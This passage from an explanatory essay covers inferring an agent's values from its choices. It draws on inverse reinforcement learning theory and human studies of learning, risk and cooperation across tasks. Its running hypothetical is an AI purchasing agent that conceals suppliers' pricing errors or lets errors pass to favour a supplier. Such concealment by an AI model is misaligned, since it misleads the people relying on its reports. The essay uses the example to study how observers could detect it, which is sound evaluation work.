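The most informative situation depends on the agent. Information is greatest when *p* is one half, which happens when the outside push exactly cancels the agent's own weight. An observer learns most about an agent with a weight of 2 by giving it a reason worth 2 to lie, and less than half as much by removing every incentive.

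Psychologists who design tests face the same problem. A question that nearly everyone gets right, or nearly everyone gets wrong, can't separate good students from average ones. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* (Schmitt, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2013) applies this to aggression. It treats a severe provocation as an easy question, because many people react aggressively to it, and a very mild one as a hard question. The model closely resembles the Rasch model from ability testing, which has the same form as the rule for honesty: the log-odds of a correct answer are the person's ability minus the question's difficulty.

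Strong situations reduce differences between people without necessarily removing them. Schmitt and colleagues point to three earlier studies in which people with aggressive personalities reported significantly more anger than others even after a strong provocation. They also suggest that some people are "strong persons", with traits so extreme that they behave much the same in every situation. An agent with a weight of 8 on honesty would still tell the truth 88% of the time under a push of 6 towards lying. In ordinary work it would behave just like an agent with a weight of 4, and they would differ only under a large temptation.

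In the studies of occupations, conscientiousness could predict performance poorly among nuclear technicians even if they differ in it as much as poets do, and care about it just as much, because their work gives them few chances to show it. The two weights in the example likewise stay 2 apart in every row of the table.

A constraint has a more extreme effect than an incentive. If the software blocks a payment until the totals match, the agent can't keep quiet about an error. The term for that option drops out of the softmax sum, and the agent corrects the error every time, whatever its weight on honesty. The corrections are therefore no evidence about that weight, however many there are.

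### The value has to be at stake

A weak situation can also be uninformative. Suppose the agent has to choose between two suppliers with the same price and delivery date, and it has nothing to disclose about either. Nobody is pressuring it to pick one, but an observer would learn nothing about its honesty from the choice. To reveal a trait, a situation must give people an occasion to express it, which psychologists call trait activation.

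The softmax rule can include this as well. Let *d* be how much more honest one option is than the other, *w* the agent's weight on honesty and *c* the outside push:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{dishonest})} = w\,d + c \qquad\qquad \text{information about } w = d^2\, p(1-p)$$

When choosing between the two suppliers raises no question of honesty, *d* is 0, so the weight has no effect on the choice and the information is zero however weak the situation. If the choice is between the full truth and a slight exaggeration, *d* might be 0.5. When evenly balanced, that choice gives a quarter as much information as an evenly balanced choice between the truth and an outright lie. A task is therefore informative only if the options clearly differ in honesty and the outside push leaves the agent's choice in doubt.

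According to Schmitt and colleagues, Cooper and Withey advised psychologists to take great care to pair each trait with situations that call on it. Schmitt and colleagues followed this advice in their model of aggression by using mildly provoking situations instead of ones with no provocation. A situation with no provocation may differ in kind from the others, because nobody in it has anything to be aggressive about.

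### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

An observer can make up for a strong situation by collecting more data, unless the behaviour carries no information at all. Reward inference has a further problem that more data from the same environment can't solve. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that many different reward functions would usually fit even unlimited observations of an agent that chooses exactly as the observer assumes.

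The simplest case is a reward function that gives every act and outcome the same number. It makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits anything done by an agent that always chooses a best option. If we assume softmax choice instead, an agent with this reward would choose at random, so the reward no longer fits all behaviour. Other ambiguities remain even under that assumption.

One of them is potential shaping. The observer gives each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a*:

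$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward with each step of delay. The agent gains the potential of each state when it enters and loses it when it leaves, so over a whole sequence of moves everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent's choices can't change. An agent will therefore behave the same way with either reward.

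In this example, the purchasing agent can either report an error or keep quiet, and keeping quiet earns it nothing. If it reports the error, the supplier either corrects the quote or refuses. We ignore discounting for simplicity.

| | Wants the right price | The same reward, shaped | Wants to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports the error | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Supplier then corrects it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
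| Supplier then refuses | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Total if the supplier corrects it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total if the supplier refuses | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Giving the state "error reported" a potential of 1 turns the first reward into the middle one. The two rewards have the same total whatever the supplier does, although the middle one looks like a different motive because the agent receives it as soon as it reports the error.

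The third reward describes an agent with a different motive. As long as the supplier corrects every error, it gives the same totals as the other two, and with β at 1 all three predict that the agent will report 73% of errors. If the supplier starts to refuse, the third still predicts 73%, but the first two predict 50%, because under them the agent no longer gains anything by reporting. Even years of data from the cooperative supplier therefore couldn't show whether the agent cares about honesty or only about the price.

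This can happen even if the supplier isn't perfectly cooperative. Suppose it corrects four errors in five. Reporting is then worth 0.8 on average to an agent that wants the right price, and a reward of 0.8 for the report itself would fit the agent's behaviour equally well. If the supplier later corrects only one error in five, an agent with the first reward would report 55% of errors, and an agent with the second would report 69%. Skalse and colleagues call the change from one reward to the other *S′*-redistribution. It moves reward among the possible results of an act while keeping the act's average reward the same.

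### Which ambiguities matter when the environment changes

Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent follows the softmax rule, unlimited data on its choices determine its reward up to potential shaping and *S′*-redistribution. Whether this remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the observer plans to use the reward.

Choosing the wrong account of why the agent reports errors does no harm if the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate show that, in the original environment, every reward that fits the agent's choices ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order. An observer could therefore use any of these rewards to train another agent for the same work.

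Potential shaping remains harmless if the consequences of acts change, because the gains and losses still cancel, but not if the new agent discounts the future differently. The gain on entering a state comes one step before the loss on leaving it, so the two balance at only one discount rate. An agent that cared less about the future might pursue the early gain and ignore the later loss.

*S′*-redistribution is the more serious problem because it depends on how likely each result was in the old environment. If an act's consequences change, the rewards that fit the old behaviour can give that act any average value in the new environment. Skalse and Abate add that even a small change in one part of the environment removes any guarantee, because two of the rewards that fit the old behaviour will always be as far apart in the new environment as the paper's measure of distance allows.

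These worst-case results show that the data don't rule out a badly wrong reward, not that a sensible program would choose one. They also depend on letting the reward vary with an act's outcome as well as with the act itself. An observer with good reason to expect a simple reward could rule out many of the strange ones. But in the supplier example, wanting the right price and wanting to report are both simple, so a preference for simplicity would not help decide between them.

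### Mistakes and preferences

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns values into choices. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what happens if the observer has to learn the reward and the behavioural model together from the same record of behaviour. As Skalse and Abate summarize the result, some degenerate solutions always fit the data but get the agent's values badly wrong, and preferring the simplest overall explanation does not rule them out.

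The softmax rule uses only the product of β and the agent's values, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. An agent that reports nine errors in ten might value honesty at 2.2 and tend to choose what it values most, or value honesty at −2.2 and tend to choose what it values least. It might also have no preference and report 90% of errors out of habit.

The second explanation is absurd for most agents, but the observer rejects it because of what they already believe about agents. The record of choices doesn't rule it out. The difficulty is more serious when both explanations are plausible. If the agent lets some errors pass to protect a supplier it favours, an observer who assumes carelessness will never discover this by fitting rewards to the choices. (Researchers have also fitted preferences and decision errors together in language models, a subject for "Whether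 utilities fitted to a model's choices predict its other behaviour".)

Skalse and Abate show that an observer can use the softmax model to find the best way of behaving in the original environment even if the agent's choices follow quite a different rule. This works as long as the agent never rules out an option completely and takes its best option most often. For the inferred reward to rank every possible way of behaving correctly, the model can be wrong only about the value of β. People discount delayed rewards in ways the standard models don't allow for, so observers of people can't count on meeting this stricter condition.

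### What a second environment adds

Giving the purchasing agent a supplier that refuses to correct errors would show whether it cares about honesty or about the price. In any one environment, some changes to an agent's reward can't be detected from its behaviour. Observing the same agent in two environments leaves only the changes that are undetectable in both. Ideally, the only one left is adding the same constant to every reward, which never affects which behaviour is best.

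Earlier researchers had proved that observing an agent in two environments can be enough to identify its reward, but they assumed that the observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why this assumption matters, using the example of an agent that prefers one of two states. Its actions have no effect on which state comes next in the first environment, and only a slight effect in the second. Exact knowledge of its behaviour in both would identify the reward, but real data are never exact, and a reward with the opposite sign fits almost as well. In a third environment, where actions largely determine the next state, a program trained on the opposite reward would seek out the state that the agent wanted to avoid.

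The first environment has the same problem as the choice between two identical suppliers. The agent's actions there can't affect what it cares about, so we can't infer what it wants from them.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are, using an angle θ between the sets of changes that each leaves undetectable. Suppose that the agent's behaviour in each environment is within ε₀ of the best possible according to the inferred reward. A program that uses this reward in any new environment will then lose, by the standard of the agent's true reward, at most

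$$\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon_0}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

The constants η and σ depend on the environment and on how random the agent's choices are. The guarantee covers every change in the consequences of actions, as long as θ is greater than zero. But the bound is about 66 times as large when θ is 10 degrees as when it is 90, so a second supplier that behaved almost like the first would add little information.

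An observer with data from only one environment gets a weaker guarantee. The inferred reward will work in new environments that are similar enough to the old one, but the possible error grows as they become less similar. This supports extrapolating from one cooperative supplier to another, but offers little support for extrapolating to a hostile one.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a simulated grid where wind pushed the agent off course. A program inferred a reward from one agent in a north wind and another in an east wind, then used that reward in a south wind and in a windless grid where the controls had changed. The stronger the wind in training, the more the two environments differed and the better the reward transferred.

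The bound can be far too large to be useful in practice. With the usual softmax randomness, it grows exponentially as the agent's choices become more predictable. When an agent almost always does the same thing, its behaviour reveals very little about the size of its preferences, as in what psychologists call a strong situation.

The condition also requires the two environments to have the same states and available actions, and to differ only in the consequences of those actions. The agent must also visit every state. Replacing a cooperative supplier with a hostile one meets these requirements if the agent still checks quotes and reports errors in the same way. Switching to negotiation doesn't, because it involves actions, such as bluffing, that are not part of checking quotes.

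### Choosing where to watch

If environments differ in how much they reveal about an agent's reward, an observer should choose them carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing them. The method first uses the agent's behaviour in each available environment to roughly estimate its reward. It then repeatedly selects the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain.

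They measure information by how sharply the agent's behaviour would change if its reward changed slightly. For a single choice between honesty and lying, with β at 1, this measure is the same *p*(1 − *p*) as in the table of outside pushes. It is therefore closely related to psychologists' idea of a weak situation. Where the measure is zero for some part of the reward, no number of observations in that environment will help reveal that part.

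In one experiment, the agent looked for rewards in 100 random mazes. When the program chose the mazes from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to become as accurate as it did with 100 when it cycled through them. It often chose mazes where the agent couldn't reach any of the goals. If such a maze was otherwise open, the agent wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares.

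In another experiment, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations from sets of ten environments, then tested the inferred reward in 1,000 new ones. The table shows the loss in the worst new environment, multiplied by 100.

| How the program chose environments | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| One environment throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Each in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
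| Most informative, from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |

When the environments were evenly varied, choosing them carefully added little to the benefit of using several. Careful choice mattered much more when some environments were near-duplicates and others were unusual. When all ten revealed the same things about the reward, every method did about equally well.

Villin and colleagues also proved that the possible loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, so more demonstrations, such as years of quotes from cooperative suppliers, can't reduce it.

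The theory assumes that the agent has one fixed reward, that this reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already knows, and that the observer knows how random the agent's choices are. Villin and colleagues keep the first two assumptions but relax the third, which introduces an extra error.

### Rewards for a different task

A reward defined over one set of states can't be used in a task with different states unless something connects the two sets. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, try to learn that connection. A neural network compresses the states of two source tasks into a smaller set of shared features, and the program infers a reward that depends only on those features. A new agent then learns a third task from this reward, without demonstrations of that task.

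For example, two simulated four-legged robots learned to run with different pairs of legs disabled. Their legs moved very differently, but their torsos moved similarly, so a reward based on the torso could apply to a robot with another pair of legs disabled. Robots trained on the inferred reward scored 87% and 88% of the expert's score in two new versions of the task. A two-legged running robot trained this way scored 91%, compared with 70% under the best of three rival methods.

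In a harder test, the program inferred a reward from two tasks in which a robot arm fed a disabled person, then used it to train the arm to scratch the person's itch. The arm scored −3.8, compared with −1.2 for the expert and −10.1 for the best rival method. But the new task had a different goal, which the inferred reward didn't supply, so Gui and Doshi had to add a bonus for reaching the right place. The inferred reward may still have captured how to move carefully towards a person.

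The method works only if the network's compressed representations of good behaviour are similar in the old and new tasks. That is plausible for running robots. For the purchasing agent, the network's learned features would have to represent honest negotiation and honest handling of quotes similarly, but whether the two are alike is close to what the observer was trying to find out. Even if this condition held, the experiments are about movement, so they don't test whether an agent would keep to a value when it conflicted with something else the agent wanted.

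### Separating altruism from self-interest

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study something closer to a value in the everyday sense. An agent that helps a partner may care about the partner, or it may simply enjoy the work. They assume that each agent's total reward combines its own reward with the average reward of the others in its group:

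$$R_i = r_i + \lambda_i \times \text{average of } r_k \text{ over the other agents } k$$

Here *rᵢ* is agent *i*'s own reward, and λᵢ is its altruism. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 cares about the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with a negative λ wants the others to do badly.

Data from one group often can't separate an agent's altruism from what it wants for itself, because a change in either can have the same effect on its behaviour. In a different group, the agent's own wants stay the same, but its altruism is directed at people who want different things. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that if each agent appears in two groups that behave differently enough, unlimited data identify its altruism exactly and its own reward up to a constant. One extra agent is enough to form the groups.

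Simulations support the theorem. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the best method's error in estimating altruism was 0.024 when it used several groups and 0.352 when it used only one. In a simulated kitchen, three slightly antisocial chefs worked in changing pairs. The method inferred what each chef wanted well enough for the researchers to build an artificial partner with any chosen level of altruism, from very hostile to very generous. A rival method didn't separate the two motives properly. When the researchers used its results to make a partner more altruistic, the chef working with that partner did no better and sometimes did worse.

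However, the chefs and the other simulated agents all followed the assumed formula, so each had a single level of altruism regardless of whom it was with. Villin and Dimitrakakis say that this assumption keeps the problem simple and could be relaxed.

### One reward for every setting

All these methods depend on the assumption that one reward governs the agent's behaviour in every setting, which the evidence from psychology puts in doubt. The children at the summer camp had different patterns of aggression towards adults and other children, and in the studies that Lakey reviews, how anxious or supportive people seemed depended heavily on whom they were with. People like this would not have a single level of altruism for a program to infer.

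If the assumption is false, the method can fail without any warning. Suppose an observer wants to separate the purchasing agent's weight on honesty from its weight on money, and watches it in two settings. With quotes, telling the truth saves one unit of money, and the agent is honest 90% of the time. In negotiation, telling the truth costs one unit, and the agent is honest 45% of the time. The log-odds are 2.2 and −0.2. If the same weights apply in both settings, then

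$$h + m = 2.2 \qquad\qquad h - m = -0.2$$

and the solution is a weight of 1.0 on honesty (*h*) and 1.2 on money (*m*). This reward fits both settings perfectly.

Now suppose the agent's true weight on money is 0.2, and its weight on honesty is 2 with quotes and 0 in negotiation. Its log-odds would again be 2.2 and −0.2. The observer would have the same data, draw the same conclusion and be wrong about both weights. A larger sample from the two settings would make the observer more confident without correcting the error.

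A third setting can expose the mistake. The manufacturer could give the agent quotes in which reporting an error costs one unit of money, perhaps because the error is in the manufacturer's favour. If the agent has a single reward, it will be honest 45% of the time, as in negotiation. If honesty about quotes has its own weight of 2, it will be honest 86% of the time. The first two settings couldn't test this because, with two unknown weights, some solution was bound to fit, so the good fit was no evidence that the agent had a single reward.

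A theorist could reply that the agent still has one reward function, which gives honesty a different value in negotiation. This is formally correct, and it fits the if-then view, in which rewards can depend on features of the situation. But it weakens the case for transfer, because to predict the agent's behaviour in negotiation from the quotes, an observer would need evidence that the two values are related, in this agent or in others like it.

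## Whether people's preferences carry over from task to task

If an agent pursues the same reward in every setting, parameters estimated from its choices in one task should also fit its choices in another. Psychologists and economists have tested this in people, mostly by estimating how they learn, how randomly they choose or how much risk they accept. The results bear only indirectly on a value such as honesty, but these are the human studies closest to reward inference.

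### Three learning games

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) asked 291 people aged 8 to 30 to play three learning games in one session. They compared results for the 247 who performed well enough in all three.

In the butterfly game, players learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. A correct guess won a point 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. In the coin game, one of two boxes gave a coin 75% of the time and the other never did, and the boxes swapped roles without warning. In the key game, players learned which of three keys went with each picture, with up to five pictures to remember at once. The right key always won a point and a wrong key never did.

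The researchers' models assume that players expect a certain value from each option and adjust it after every outcome:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here *r* is 1 for a win and 0 for no win, and α is the learning rate. If a player expects 0.5 from a box and finds a coin, a learning rate of 0.2 raises the expectation to 0.6, and a rate of 0.8 raises it to 0.9. Players can have one rate for gains and another for losses, where a loss just means winning nothing. The softmax rule then turns expected values into choices, with decision noise equal to 1/β. (For the key game, the noise number is the chance of pressing a key at random.)

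The same people had very different numbers in different games. The average learning rate from gains was 0.07 in the key game, 0.22 in the butterfly game and 0.77 in the coin game, where the boxes kept swapping and players had to adjust quickly. The numbers varied more between games than between people playing the same game.

People could still have kept their rank order, so Eckstein and colleagues checked whether each person's number in one game predicted their corresponding number in another, after allowing for age. The coefficients below can be read roughly as correlations.

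| Fitted number | Butterfly and coin games | Butterfly and key games | Coin and key games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision noise | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate from gains | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Learning rate from losses | – | – | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | – | 0.10 | – |

Dashes mark pairs where at least one model did not estimate that number. The figures for forgetting and for the coin and key games were not statistically significant. Of two people the same age, the one who chose more randomly in the butterfly game would also do so in the coin game about 59% of the time. Between the coin and key games, the chance is 51%.

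The learning rate from losses even changed with age in opposite directions. In the coin game it fell during childhood and was lowest at about 13 to 15, while in the key game it rose into early adulthood. The rules may explain this difference. Winning nothing in the key game proves that the key was wrong, but in the coin game even the right box is empty a quarter of the time, so one empty box is a poor reason to switch. To win as many points as possible, a player should react strongly to losses in the key game and weakly in the coin game.

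Similarity between games seemed to matter. The butterfly game had more in common with each of the other two than they had with each other, and it was the only game that predicted the others. This fits the if-then view that behaviour carries over between situations that share features. But three games give only three pairs to compare, and a reviewer of the paper doubted that any of the games were very similar. The reviewer pointed out that rewards work differently even in the butterfly and key games, because they depend on chance only in the butterfly game.

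### Checking the method with simulated players

These coefficients might be low only because a few hundred choices give rough estimates. To check, Eckstein and colleagues simulated players whose parameter values were the same in every game, then analysed their choices in the same way as those of real players. For the simulated players, each parameter's estimate in one game predicted its estimate in the others. The correlations for real players were significantly lower than those for simulated players in most comparisons.

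The two exceptions were decision noise between the butterfly and key games and the learning rate from gains between the butterfly and coin games. The coefficient for that learning rate was only 0.13, so the result may reflect the imprecision of the comparison more than how well the learning rate carried over.

The simulation shows that too few choices and a poor fitting method can't fully explain the inconsistency. But it can't show that the models were right, because the simulated players followed them exactly. *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown* (Nassar and Gold, 2013) shows how an incomplete model can mislead. Nassar and Gold simulated learners who learned faster after a surprise, then fitted a model with a fixed learning rate. The model passed standard tests of fit, but it overestimated how fast the learners usually learned and treated some of their adaptation as random choice. If the three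 games required different amounts of such adaptation, a lasting characteristic could look like several unrelated ones. Eckstein and colleagues accept that errors in their models could explain some of the inconsistency.

Decision noise carried over better than most of the other numbers, but this may have little to do with what people want. Players differed most in their general engagement with the games, such as how often they chose correctly, how quickly they responded and how few turns they missed. Players who made noisier choices also tended to perform worse in all three games. Similarly, in the video-game study in Lakey's review, a player's skill carried over well from one set of teammates to another.

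These numbers don't measure people's values, because the researchers told everyone to collect points or coins and the models assume that everyone wanted to. But inferring a value from choices requires an assumption about how noisy the choices are, and these results make it risky to borrow that assumption from another task. Average noise corresponds to a β of about 10.5 in the butterfly game and 3 in the coin game. Under the softmax rule, a player would choose an option worth 0.2 points more than the alternative 89% of the time in the butterfly game and 65% of the time in the coin game. An observer who used the butterfly β to interpret the coin game would estimate the difference in value as 0.06 instead of 0.2, and might conclude that the player no longer cared much about winning.

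### Risk-taking in the laboratory

Risk preference is closer to what reward inference is meant to estimate. In the standard economic model, someone who prefers a guaranteed $50 to a 50% chance of $100 has a utility function in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The same function should apply to all of that person's decisions about money, so their choices between lotteries should help predict their choices about insurance.

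In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. In the behavioural tasks, participants chose between lotteries, turned over cards or pumped up a simulated balloon, usually for real money. Questionnaires asked how willing they were to take risks, and other questions asked about risky things they did, such as smoking, drinking and gambling. The table gives the average correlations within and between these three kinds of measure.

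| | Behavioural tasks | Stated willingness | Reported activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Stated willingness | | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Reported activities | | | 0.18 |

If scores on two behavioural tasks correlate at 0.08, the bolder of two people in one task would also be the bolder in the other only about 53% of the time. When the researchers ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages looked almost as they would if the ranks had been assigned at random.

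Frey and colleagues found a general factor of risk preference, a single dimension that accounted for much of what the questionnaires and the reported activities had in common. Scores on this factor were very stable, correlating at 0.85 over six months among the 109 people who took the tests again. Narrower factors, such as financial and recreational risk-taking, accounted for about two-fifths of the variation the model explained. But the general factor explained little or nothing of what people did in the behavioural tasks, such as those involving balloons and lotteries. Someone who inferred people's appetite for risk from those tasks would therefore have missed the lasting differences between them that the questionnaires measured.

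Because the general factor comes from self-reports, it may partly reflect self-image. Frey and colleagues think it reflects more than that, and cite a review of research on impulsivity, a related trait. People's descriptions of their own impulsivity correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others, while behavioural tasks correlated with those descriptions at only about 0.1.

Results from similar tasks agreed more closely, and the lottery tasks formed a small factor of their own. Even so, the method seems to matter a great deal. *The effect of domain and framing on elicited risk aversion* (2022) cites several studies that measured the same people's risk aversion in different ways, and all found that the results depended on the method.

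One fitted preference, ambiguity aversion (a dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown), has carried over more successfully. In *Modeling decision-making under uncertainty with qualitative outcomes* (2025), people who were more averse to ambiguity in medical choices were also more averse to it in choices about money. A one-unit increase in one domain went with an increase of 0.76 in the other among people tested in person, and 0.37 among those tested online. These slopes depend on how much people vary in each domain, so they can't be compared directly with the correlations above, but they do show that some features of how people choose extend beyond money.

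### Insurance and retirement savings

Laboratory stakes are usually small, and people may not take them seriously. *How General Are Risk Preferences* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) examined decisions with larger consequences, using the benefits that 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa chose in 2004. Each employee chose how much cover to buy for health care, prescription drugs, dental care, and short-term and long-term disability. They also decided how much of their contributions to a 401(k), an American retirement savings account, to put into the safest funds.

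People's choices correlated more strongly when the decisions were similar. The rank correlation was 0.59 between short-term and long-term disability cover, 0.40 between health and drug cover, and 0.23 between health and short-term disability cover. Retirement savings correlated with the insurance choices at only 0.03 to 0.06. By the conversion used earlier, someone who bought more short-term disability cover than a colleague would also buy more long-term cover about 70% of the time, but would be the more cautious investor only about 51% of the time.

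People who expect to be ill might buy more of every kind of insurance without being more cautious, so Einav and colleagues controlled for each employee's predicted and actual claims. The correlations between insurance choices fell only slightly. The links between savings and the two kinds of disability insurance, already tiny, disappeared.

This is better evidence for transfer than the laboratory tasks provide. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as detailed facts about the employee, such as age and income. But employees made all five insurance choices on the same worksheet during the same enrolment period, and chose their investments separately. Some of the agreement may come from the shared format, for example if people tended to tick the middle option on every line.

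Einav and colleagues also found that a single level of risk aversion could explain the choices of just over 30% of employees across all six decisions. This test was lenient because it let employees become more or less cautious from one decision to another, as long as they all shifted together. Other economists tested the stricter claim that people keep the same absolute level of risk aversion across car and home insurance, and rejected it.

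Savings and health insurance choices agreed more closely among older employees, and generally among those who seemed more likely to make good financial decisions. Perhaps people who understand their options express the same preference more accurately in each choice. If so, some of the inconsistency among other employees would come from mistakes, and an observer who inferred a new preference from each decision would misread confusion as a change in what they wanted.

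### Could the tasks simply be unreliable?

The reliability of a measure is the correlation we would expect between two uses of it on people who had not changed. Psychologists correct for the way noise lowers correlations by dividing the observed correlation by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

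In Frey and colleagues' study, people's scores on the behavioural tasks had an average correlation of 0.46 with their scores on the same tasks six months later. If we take this as the reliability of every task, correcting for measurement error raises the average correlation between tasks from 0.08 to 0.17. Even with perfect measurement, then, the bolder of two people in one task would be the bolder in another only about 55% of the time. The correction is rough and probably overstates agreement, because it counts any real change over the six months as error. When Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately, the gap between tasks and questionnaires remained.

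Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. In their results, unreliability could explain more of the weak correlation between tasks. Behavioural tasks had an average reliability of 0.25, compared with 0.61 for questionnaires about willingness to take risks, and correlated with each other at 0.20. Correcting for unreliability by dividing 0.20 by 0.25 gives 0.80, which would mean that the tasks measure nearly the same thing but with a lot of error.

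That figure is probably too high. People often do several tasks on the same day, so a passing mood can make their results agree across tasks without making those results reliable over time. The two averages also come from partly different sets of tasks. But almost all of these tasks were about money, while those in Basel and Berlin were more varied, so the higher agreement may be partly real. Low correlations between similar financial tasks are therefore weak evidence that people's risk preferences change from one such task to another.

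Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that unreliability is the main problem. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Agreement depended more on whether both measures were of the same kind, such as two questionnaires, and whether both concerned the same area of life, such as health or gambling. This is good evidence about risk measures in general, but weaker evidence about behavioural tasks, because nearly all the tasks were unreliable and there were few reliable ones to compare them with.

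The disagreement between tasks and questionnaires is harder to explain by unreliability. Their average correlation was about 0.1 or less, and correcting for reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.61 raises it only to about 0.26. The difference between insurance and savings also remains after allowing for unreliability. If the two disability choices are equally reliable, their correlation of 0.59 implies that each has a reliability of at least 0.59. A true correlation of 0.3 between disability cover and savings would then appear as 0.03 only if about 98% of the variation in savings decisions were noise.

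Strobel, Wieder and colleagues (2020) addressed unreliability more directly in *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance*. They tested 217 people, mostly students, twice, five weeks apart. Questionnaires measured how willing the participants were to make a mental effort. In a behavioural task, participants repeatedly chose between two patterns, one of which usually led to more switching between simple judgements and was therefore more tiring.

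A statistical model separated lasting differences between people from measurement error and the effects of the particular day. Both the questionnaires and the task revealed substantial lasting differences, but people who said they enjoyed mental effort were not significantly less likely to avoid it in the task. A sample of this size could easily miss a weak link. The two versions of the task were also very similar, so some of the lasting differences found with it may have been in how people approach that kind of task. Still, the result shows that two measures of what sounds like the same preference can each be stable but only weakly related.

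### Cooperation in games and elsewhere

There is stronger evidence that social preferences, or how much people care about what others get, carry over from task to task, at least in the laboratory. *Humans display a "cooperative phenotype" that is domain general and temporally stable* (Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, 2014) covers decisions by more than 1,400 people in games where cooperating cost money and benefited others. People who cooperated more in one game tended to cooperate more in others, and decisions made an average of 124 days apart were about as closely related as decisions in different games. Cooperation in the games was related to what people said about themselves and to a measure of cooperation that required real effort.

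This supports the idea that a single number for altruism, like the one Villin and Dimitrakakis gave each simulated chef, could describe people in more than one game. But willingness to cooperate was unrelated to willingness to pay to punish people who broke a game's norms. An observer who inferred a general concern for the group from someone's cooperation would have had no basis for expecting that person to punish as well.

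*On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) compared how people behaved in several games with how they behaved when they had a chance to help or give in the field, and with how they said they had behaved in the past. Behaviour in the games explained both poorly.

The two studies are compatible. Games of this kind share features such as explicit payoffs and money provided by the experimenter, so a tendency can hold across them without extending beyond games. Moreover, even a broad disposition would poorly predict whether someone helps on a single occasion. The field study therefore gives more reason to doubt that a game can predict a particular act of kindness than to doubt that some people are generally kind. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* (2018) reports that economic measures of altruism, trust, patience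 and risk-taking have also correlated only weakly with questionnaires on the five standard personality traits.

### Values that matter most to people

Researchers who study Schwartz's values ask people what is important to them and check whether their behaviour matches. How well it matches seems to depend on how important the value is to the person. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, cite an earlier study of traditional values and an index of matching behaviour. They use quantile correlations, which measure how closely two things are related around a chosen point in their distributions instead of across everyone at once.

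| Importance of tradition | Correlation with behaviour one year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Low (10th percentile) | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| High (90th percentile) | 0.63 | 0.66 |

A small difference in how much people value tradition predicts their behaviour much better when they already value it highly. In the inferred-reward models described earlier, however, raising the weight on honesty from 0 to 1 changes the log-odds of an honest act by the same amount as raising it from 4 to 5.

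Lake and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in how stable values and traits were over time. Over two years, 2,875 Australian adults repeatedly chose the most and least important of five values from a varied list, and 2,424 of them also completed a personality questionnaire. More important values tended to be more stable. Traits were about equally stable whether they were strong or weak, and often slightly less stable at the extremes. Lake and colleagues suggest that people act more often on the values they hold most strongly, and that acting on a value reinforces it.

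This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. People may also answer more consistently about values they care about than about those they seldom think about. If so, some of the difference would come from how reliably the values were measured. The figures for behaviour cover only tradition, which may be unusually easy to act on through regular customs, and they come from an index of behaviour rather than single acts.

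If strong values also carried over best between situations, that would help an observer of the purchasing agent. Lake and colleagues measured stability over time, so their results don't show whether this is true. Someone who cares deeply about tradition might keep every family custom for decades and still be the first to abandon old practices at work.

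## Whether AI models behave alike across tasks

In some ways an AI model is easier to study than a person. Researchers can give it the same task hundreds of times, start each run with no memory of the last, and read a full record of what it did. They can then test, as psychologists do with people, whether a model that does more of something than another model in one kind of task also does more of it in other kinds.

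In such a study each model counts as one individual. The manufacturer's purchasing agent would be one of these models running inside a harness, the software that lets it read files, send messages and use other tools.

### Working style in twelve kinds of task

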